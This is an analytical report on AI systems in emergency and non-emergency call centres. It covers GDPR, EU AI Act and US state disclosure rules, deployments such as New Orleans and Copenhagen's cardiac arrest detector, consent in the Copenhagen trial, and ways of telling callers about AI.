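The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk, and it deals more clearly with calls made by bystanders. The centre collects the caller's voice and phone number directly from the caller, so Article 13 requires it to inform the caller at that time. It collects the patient's details from someone else, so Article 14 generally gives it up to a month to inform the patient. It does not have to do so if this is impossible, for example because nobody learns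 who the patient was. The GDPR does not protect data about people who have died, although individual countries may have their own rules.

The information includes who is using the data, for what purpose and on what legal basis. The centre has to mention AI specifically only if it makes certain decisions solely by automated means. It might therefore disclose in its privacy notice that it analyzes calls to help its staff, but not that it uses AI to do so. Police forces that process calls to investigate crimes follow a separate EU directive.

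Article 9 requires an additional justification for using health data. One possibility is protecting someone's vital interests, but this applies only if the person the data describes cannot give consent, so it suits an unconscious patient better than a caller who describes their own chest pain. Centres can more often use the provision for health care under EU or national law, which requires professional secrecy but not consent.

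The vital-interests provision would not normally justify training a detector on old recordings either, because the training does not protect the people in them. The developer would need another legal basis, such as rules for research.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An alert that the dispatcher can weigh and dismiss is not such a decision. But in *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score was itself a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. By analogy, a centre that required dispatchers to obey every alert might turn the alerts into automated decisions. An AI voice system that left callers waiting because it rated their calls less urgent could raise the same problem.

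Under Article 22(4), a centre would need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards, to justify such a decision. Showing that it used health data to save lives would not be enough. Callers would also be entitled to meaningful information about how the system reached its decision. Even with a detector as secret as Copenhagen's, a company could not refuse this outright by citing trade secrets, because the Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a court or regulator must weigh the company's interests against the person's.

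The United Kingdom rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use health data. A dispatcher who just clicks to confirm every alert might not count as meaningfully involved.

### When the software is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software can be a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease in individual patients. A detector sold to help recognize cardiac arrest probably qualifies. General translation or transcription software usually doesn't, because it only conveys what people have said. Software that sorts patients without making a clinical assessment may not qualify either.

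Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An outside body must assess devices in these classes, so those that use AI are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The rules for them apply from 2 August 2028, eight months after those for Annex III.

A cardiac arrest detector could belong to both groups. For systems in both, the amended Act requires the medical device assessment but doesn't make clear which start date applies. The European Commission adds to the uncertainty by using point 5(d) to classify systems when Article 6(1) does not apply.

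The answer could affect patients' rights as well as the date. Articles 26(11) and 86 cover only high-risk systems in Annex III, so a supplier might argue that they do not apply to a detector that is high-risk as a medical device. Patients would then have fewer rights to information about a detector because it had a recognized medical function. It makes more sense to treat a system that meets the description in point 5(d) as an Annex III system even if it is also a medical device.

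In the United States, federal law excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An alert that gives no reasons would probably not meet this condition.

### State and federal rules in the United States

American laws on AI disclosure differ in whether they apply to public bodies. Texas has one of the broadest, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, which requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, even if this is obvious. The act appears to cover city and county agencies, so they would have to tell callers when an AI voice answers an emergency line.

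For health care, the Texas law also requires that the notice go to the patient or the patient's personal representative. In an emergency, the notice can wait until it is reasonably possible to give it. This addresses unconscious patients more directly than the EU's AI Act does. But the rule defines health care as the work of licensed, registered or certified professionals, so it may not cover every call-taker.

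California's SB 896, passed in 2024, applies to state agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about government services and benefits. In audio communications, they must disclose the use of AI at the start and the end, and explain how to reach a human employee. The law could apply to the California Highway Patrol, a state agency that answers some 911 calls, but it does not cover centres run by cities or counties. Another California law, AB 3030, requires similar notices for AI-generated messages about patients' clinical information, but only from health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices.

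Other state laws are aimed at businesses. Utah's rules on generative AI mainly cover consumer transactions and regulated professions, and Maine's chatbot law covers trade and commerce. California's older bot law covers online bots that mislead people to sell something or influence a vote. None of these laws was written for emergency calls, and a public 911 centre would usually fall outside them.

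Laws on recording calls do not necessarily require centres to tell callers about AI. Washington State, home to the Seattle and Snohomish County centres, generally requires everyone's consent to record a private call, but it exempts recordings of incoming calls to emergency communication centres. The exemption was written for recording, so it doesn't clearly settle what callers should be told when a supplier's software also analyzes their words.

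A 2024 federal health rule goes further than disclosure by requiring a qualified human translator to review machine translations of text where accuracy is essential. It applies to health programmes that receive certain federal funding, which may include some ambulance services but not every 911 centre. Waiting for that review during an emergency text exchange could take longer than bringing in an interpreter.

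## Whether callers should be told, and how

European law will require emergency centres to give notice of some AI that callers can't hear, but it doesn't specify the form of the notice. Many American centres can decide what to tell callers. "Telling callers about AI" can mean several things, and a good argument for one may not support another.

### Four things a centre might owe a caller

A centre could owe its callers any of the following:

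- the knowledge that the voice on the line is a machine
- the knowledge that a machine is listening to the call or translating it
- a way to refuse the machine and still get help
- an account afterwards of what part the machine played

A caller who mistakes an AI voice for a dispatcher may assume that the listener has noticed the fear in their voice or understood a hint. But when a dispatcher answers and a detector runs in the background, the caller correctly believes that a person is listening. The argument against deceiving callers about the voice is therefore not a reason to announce the detector. Announcing it would need another justification, such as the privacy of what callers say.

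Callers have a stronger reason to know about translation software, because they may be the only ones who can suspect a mistake, for example when the dispatcher's next question makes no sense.

Telling callers about an AI system is different from letting them refuse it. Someone who asks for a person to take a noise complaint mainly accepts a longer wait, but a bystander who asked the centre to switch off its cardiac arrest detector would give up a possible safeguard on behalf of a patient who has no say.

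Telling people about the AI after the call doesn't delay the call, and patients who were unconscious throughout can be told too. But it comes too late to help anyone correct an error during the call.

### What centres tell callers now

AI has answered some 911 calls in New Orleans since 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. In TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), the agency's director says it has done so for about two years, which would put the start in 2024. The AI takes a call only if every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a known crash. If the caller confirms that they are calling about that crash, the AI tells them that the city is already dealing with it and that they need not wait unless they were in the crash or can add something new.

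Aron Culotta and Nick Mattei, two Tulane University professors who study AI, told reporters that the city does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to an AI system. Telling them matters because the AI leaves callers to decide whether to hang up. A driver who has seen a second crash around the corner might accept a dispatcher's word that help is coming, but might say more if they knew they were talking to a machine. The agency says callers can reach a person when they need one, but callers who think they are talking to a person won't ask for one.

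The agency's spokesperson also promised that callers in life-threatening emergencies will always hear a human voice first. That seems hard to guarantee, because the AI answers calls based on the caller's location, before anyone knows what the call is about.

San Diego County put an AI voice on its non-emergency line in March 2026. According to Police1, the voice first offers to continue in Spanish and then listens to the reason for the call, but the report does not give its exact opening words. An official said that a few callers become frustrated when they realise they are talking to a bot (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*), so at least some callers seem to work it out only during the call. Callers can ask for a dispatcher but have to wait in a queue. On one day soon after the launch, the average wait was 128 seconds, down from 211 on the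 same day a year earlier.

The AI system in Anoka County, Minnesota, identifies itself more directly. In a demonstration call described in OKDiario's *AI is entering the emergency call system*, the voice introduced itself as "your AI system, Erik". After the caller described what might be a heart attack, the AI announced a transfer to "an agent". Here "agent" meant a human call-taker, but many companies now call their AI products agents too, so "a person" would be clearer. News reports on the system describe transfers for emergencies but do not mention whether callers with routine questions can also ask for a person.

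CBS News does not report what the assistant in Lake County, Indiana, says when it answers, or how callers can reach a person. Assistants elsewhere that are also called Ava introduced themselves as "an automated AI assistant" on Gaul's test call in Wisconsin and as an "automated assistant" in a demonstration from Kitsap County, Washington. "Automated assistant" could also describe an old-fashioned phone menu.

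Callers in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, can ask for a human at any point, according to Gov1's *Wis. counties turn to AI to manage non-emergency police calls*. In Brown County, the software transfers callers immediately if they ask for a dispatcher or sound frustrated, an official told Goska. The immediate transfer matters because few callers could realistically refuse the AI if refusing meant a long wait. Before an Oregon centre began testing AI, it sometimes kept non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes, according to OPB's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026).

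Callers are told less about software that assists a human dispatcher. The Ohio text service did not tell people it used machine translation, and callers in Copenhagen did not know about the cardiac arrest detector.

### Consent in the Copenhagen trial

During the trial, the detector analyzed what callers said, but only the dispatchers gave consent. Blomberg and colleagues treated the dispatchers as the study's participants, and the regional research ethics committee waived the need for ethical approval. Zicari and colleagues asked whether patients should have counted as participants too.

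One argument for the team's approach is that the trial tested how dispatchers respond to a message, and patients still received the usual care when the software hid an alert. But the trial was also about patients, even though the team did not measure how many survived. A visible alert could change which patient got an ambulance, and the researchers looked up patients in a national registry.

Asking for consent during the call would have been impractical. The patient was unconscious. About half of the callers in the main analysis (345 of 654) were relatives, but explaining a trial to them would have delayed chest compressions. Zicari and colleagues mention deferred consent and community consultation as alternatives common in comparable American and British studies.

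With deferred consent, researchers enroll the patient first and later ask the patient or family for permission to continue or to use the data. In Copenhagen, a later refusal could not have undone an alert. The team would also have had to approach about 590 bereaved families for the 654 calls in the main analysis, since fewer than 10% of patients generally survive.

Refusals could also have distorted the results. Dispatchers recognized 600 of the 654 arrests, or 92%. If half the families in the 54 missed cases had refused and everyone else had agreed, the measured rate would have been 96%.

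In community consultation, researchers present their plans before a trial to people who might become patients, and revise the plans in response to objections. American rules allow some emergency trials without prior consent if the researchers consult the community, publicise the trial, and inform patients or their families as soon as possible. In Copenhagen, residents could have discussed the random hiding of alerts, which some might have minded more than the software itself.

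Consultation gives no individual a veto, and the people who attend may not represent everyone. A meeting held in Danish would probably have missed many of the callers for whom the detector worked worst. Even so, consultation suits this trial better than deferred consent because it could have changed the design before any patient was affected. The project team did not involve callers or patients in designing the system, reasoning that the patients are clinically dead and that callers don't care how the system presents itself to dispatchers. That reasoning may justify leaving them out of decisions about the alert's appearance, but not out of the decision to analyze their calls.

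### The case for telling callers

Zicari and colleagues argue from human dignity that people should know whether they are dealing with a machine or another person, and should be able to reserve certain tasks for either. This is a strong reason for an AI voice to identify itself, but a weaker reason to tell callers about a detector, because they are still dealing with a person.

Callers have a privacy reason to know about software they can't hear, because they may reveal an illness, an address or a crime, and often someone else's secrets. But a notice at the start of a call can't cover every use of what they say, since recordings may later train an AI that didn't exist when the call was made. San Diego's supplier trained its AI on tens of thousands of earlier calls to the non-emergency line, and New Orleans used real 911 recordings for training too.

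Public accountability is a third reason. In 2018, the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* reported that the Copenhagen software could spot 95% of cardiac arrests and that, according to its engineers, it could hear irregular breathing. The trial later measured 85% sensitivity, using a version of the model that ignored background noise. Callers couldn't use this information during an emergency, but journalists, patients' groups and politicians could question the centre about it. Accountability therefore supports publishing the facts more than reading out a notice on every call.

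Telling callers about the AI can also have a practical benefit. Callers who know they are talking to a machine can state the problem plainly instead of hinting at it, and can ask for a person. Callers who know that software is translating can use short sentences and avoid dialect. Knowing about a cardiac arrest detector helps callers little, because they should answer the dispatcher's questions either way.

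### The case against a notice during the call

Opponents of a spoken notice can argue that it delays the call by seconds, confuses callers and makes some hang up. They can also argue that nobody in a crisis can weigh the choice it offers.

Confusion is a serious concern because many callers are already distressed. A review by the resuscitation body ILCOR (2024) cites studies in which callers' emotional state delayed the recognition of cardiac arrest and made communication harder. In one study, reassuring distraught callers delayed the instructions for chest compressions, but the callers then started compressions quickly. Taking time to calm a caller can therefore be worthwhile, but an unexpected remark about AI seems more likely to prompt a question.

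There is less evidence on hang-ups. San Diego reports that a few callers were frustrated, but not how many hung up. A centre could test whether the word "AI" makes more people hang up by randomly assigning non-emergency callers to a greeting with or without it. If 5% normally hang up, the test would need about 16,300 calls for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. Anoka County receives 733 non-emergency calls a day and could finish in a little over three weeks. The county has already compared voices and chose Eric, a male-sounding one, because callers responded better to it, according to FOX 9's *Anoka County AI*.

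A centre can tell callers that software is translating without asking for their consent. A terrified caller can't weigh the risks of machine translation against those of waiting for an interpreter. This is a reason not to ask for consent at that moment, but it doesn't justify hiding the use of software.

### What a five-second notice would cost

Copenhagen's emergency medical service handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. A five-second notice on each call would add about 180 hours a year, or half an hour a day across the centre. That is a small burden on staff, but the delay would matter more to patients in cardiac arrest.

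At the rate seen in the trial, about 850 of the 130,000 calls would concern a cardiac arrest. If the chance of survival falls by 10% a minute, a five-second delay reduces it by about 0.9%. If 10% of these patients would otherwise survive, the notice would lead to about three more deaths every four years. This is probably an overestimate, since fewer than 10% generally survive and some callers will already have started compressions.

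A five-second spoken notice would use up a quarter of the 20 seconds that dispatchers could have saved by acting on every true alert at once. It would also delay help for patients whose arrests the detector missed. Because the alerts saved no time in the trial itself, adding the notice would have left patients worse off on average than having no detector, unless the notice had some benefit of its own.

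A notice that adds five seconds to every cardiac arrest call would have to save a minute on one call in 12 to make up for the delay. An announcement about a detector seems unlikely to save that much time. A notice about translation has a better chance, because a caller who knows about the software might catch a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed for two minutes. Catching such a mistake in one call in 24 would make up for the delay, but nobody appears to have measured how often callers would do so.

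On a non-emergency line, telling callers that they are speaking to an AI adds almost no delay. The words "your AI system" add only about a second to Anoka County's greeting. Since the AI can answer at once, callers may still get help sooner than if they had waited for a person.

### Three callers

Suppose a woman calls about a stranger who has collapsed, and a detector is analyzing the conversation. She knows she is talking to a dispatcher, so she isn't being deceived about that. Learning about the detector wouldn't help her care for the patient. In the trial's main analysis, 89% of callers were at the patient's side, where they could check for breathing or start compressions, and a notice would delay both. The patient can't hear the notice, and she has no authority to refuse the detector for him. Their privacy still matters, but the centre can protect it by setting rules for how it uses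 recordings and by informing people outside the call.

A caller would have more reason to know she was talking to an AI if it were coaching her through chest compressions. Saying something like "I'm an AI assistant" would take about a second, but it is unknown whether hearing this would make her less willing to follow the instructions.

A caller hiding from an attacker may need to whisper, stay silent or pretend to order food. Telling him that an AI has answered would help, because he would know that a hint might not work. After the reports about New Orleans, one commenter quoted by TechSpot wondered what would happen if someone had to order a "pizza" and an AI answered. The agency says its AI passes on any call that isn't about the known crash, but it is unclear whether the AI would recognize that a coded request is about something else.

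A right to ask for a person doesn't help a caller who can't safely speak because an attacker is nearby. The software would also need to transfer silent or puzzling calls automatically, or let the caller press a key to reach a person. A long announcement could be dangerous if the attacker can hear the phone. A text message sent after the call to explain how the centre used AI could also be dangerous if it appears on the screen while the attacker is nearby.

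A third caller speaks little English. She may not understand an English recording about AI, and she might hang up because she thinks nobody there can understand her. Even in her own language, instructions would help her more than just being told that AI is involved. The software could tell her that a computer is translating, that she should use short sentences, and that she should say so if a question makes no sense. This might take ten seconds, while waiting for an interpreter can take minutes. But the software has to identify her language first, and if it gets that wrong, both the notice and the translation would fail.

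Telling the caller that she may refuse the translation gives her a real choice only if the centre can find an interpreter.

### What the public wants

Research on patients suggests moderate support for AI in emergencies, as long as people make the decisions. For *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) surveyed German adults about software that would suggest diagnoses, treatments and hospitals to doctors who advise ambulance crews remotely. The average acceptance score was 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 4, based on 312 of the 497 people whose responses were analyzed. Men scored slightly higher than women (3.02 against 2.82).

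These figures probably overstate acceptance among the general public. The researchers recruited volunteers through channels including websites, a patient organisation and social media, and people without a high school diploma were underrepresented. The researchers also removed 15 people whose scores were statistical outliers. Because the average was so close to the top of the scale, these people almost certainly had very low acceptance. If all 15 had given the lowest possible score, including them would reduce the average to about 2.8.

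The survey dates from late 2023 and described a system in which the doctor makes every decision, so it reveals little about an AI that answers the phone. Durdova and colleagues cite other research in which people generally accepted AI for diagnosis but rejected it for medical triage (deciding who needs help first), which is closer to what an AI does when it sorts calls.

People may also object more to AI that speaks to them than to AI that listens. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports how 17 Americans rated their comfort with five uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Software that listened to an appointment and took notes scored 4.24. A computer-generated human that told a patient they had diabetes, with no doctor present, scored 1.68.

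These averages are rough because they come from 17 people, 11 of whom had at least a master's degree. The two uses also differed in more than whether the AI spoke, since receiving a diagnosis is more upsetting than having someone take notes. In the note-taking example, the doctor asked for permission first, so the high score shows comfort with a tool that patients knew about and could refuse, not with one that listens in secret. One participant said of the note-taker, "I would rather have the opportunity to know about it, think about it", an opportunity that an emergency caller could have only before the emergency.

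In the summer of 2026, people online were alarmed when they learned about New Orleans's 911 AI from a newspaper headline, which said the city would use AI to answer calls "instead of a human". The AI had already been taking a narrow set of calls for about two years. Mattei suggested that people may feel uneasy because the government is using the technology on them, whereas they chose the devices in their own homes.

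No published experiment appears to have tested how emergency callers react to a notice about AI. Surveys of general attitudes don't show what people would do in an emergency, since someone who says they dislike AI might still talk to it if their house were on fire.

### Four forms of notice

A centre can combine several forms of notice, since each reaches different people and suits a different purpose.

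| Form | Whom it can reach | Time during the call | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken line | The caller | About 1 to 10 seconds | AI voices and live translation |
| Public information beforehand | Residents who see or hear it | None | Explaining detectors, and what to expect from an AI voice |
| Message after the call | The caller, or the patient through a hospital | None | Explaining the AI's part in one case |
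| Public register | Anyone who looks it up | None | Error rates, audits and data use |

A spoken disclosure works best as part of the greeting. The greeting has to include the word "AI", because a name such as Eric doesn't reveal that the voice is a machine. Playing a recording while the phone rings would save time, but callers might think that only a machine was available. The centre would also have to cut off the recording as soon as a dispatcher answered, so the callers who got through fastest would miss it.

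Several centres have published information in advance. In Washington State, SECOMM's web page *Aurelian Call Assistant* told residents before the launch that the new AI would not take 911 calls, and CRESA's *Meet AVA* explains an assistant on Clark County's non-emergency line. Anoka County set up a demonstration number that anyone could call, according to FOX 9's *Anoka County to use AI for non-emergency dispatch calls*. People probably learn more from trying the system than from reading a web page. Neither method reaches many visitors, and people who speak little English may miss both. Durdova and colleagues still recommend informing the population beforehand, because it may be impossible to tell patients during an emergency.

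Staff need the same information. San Diego County explained its AI to the public before the launch but did less to prepare its staff. Deputies could not answer residents' questions correctly, and some dispatchers worried that they would need the AI's permission to send a deputy.

A message after the call could state whether AI had answered, translated or raised an alert, and how to request the recording. Sending it automatically would be risky for callers in hiding, and it would often reach a bystander instead of the patient. It would be safer to provide this information on request and have hospitals tell patients they can ask for it. If the dispatcher overruled an alert, the information should include that and how often such alerts are wrong, so that the patient doesn't assume the dispatcher was careless.

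A public register lists the AI systems an agency uses, with each one's purpose, supplier and test results. It would be most useful if it also defined its measures. New Orleans audited every call during its AI's trial and announced that "100 percent were processed properly", but did not define "properly". The rules for a register could require the city to report how many callers the AI told to hang up although they had a different emergency. Copenhagen's entry could have listed the detector's error rates and downtime.
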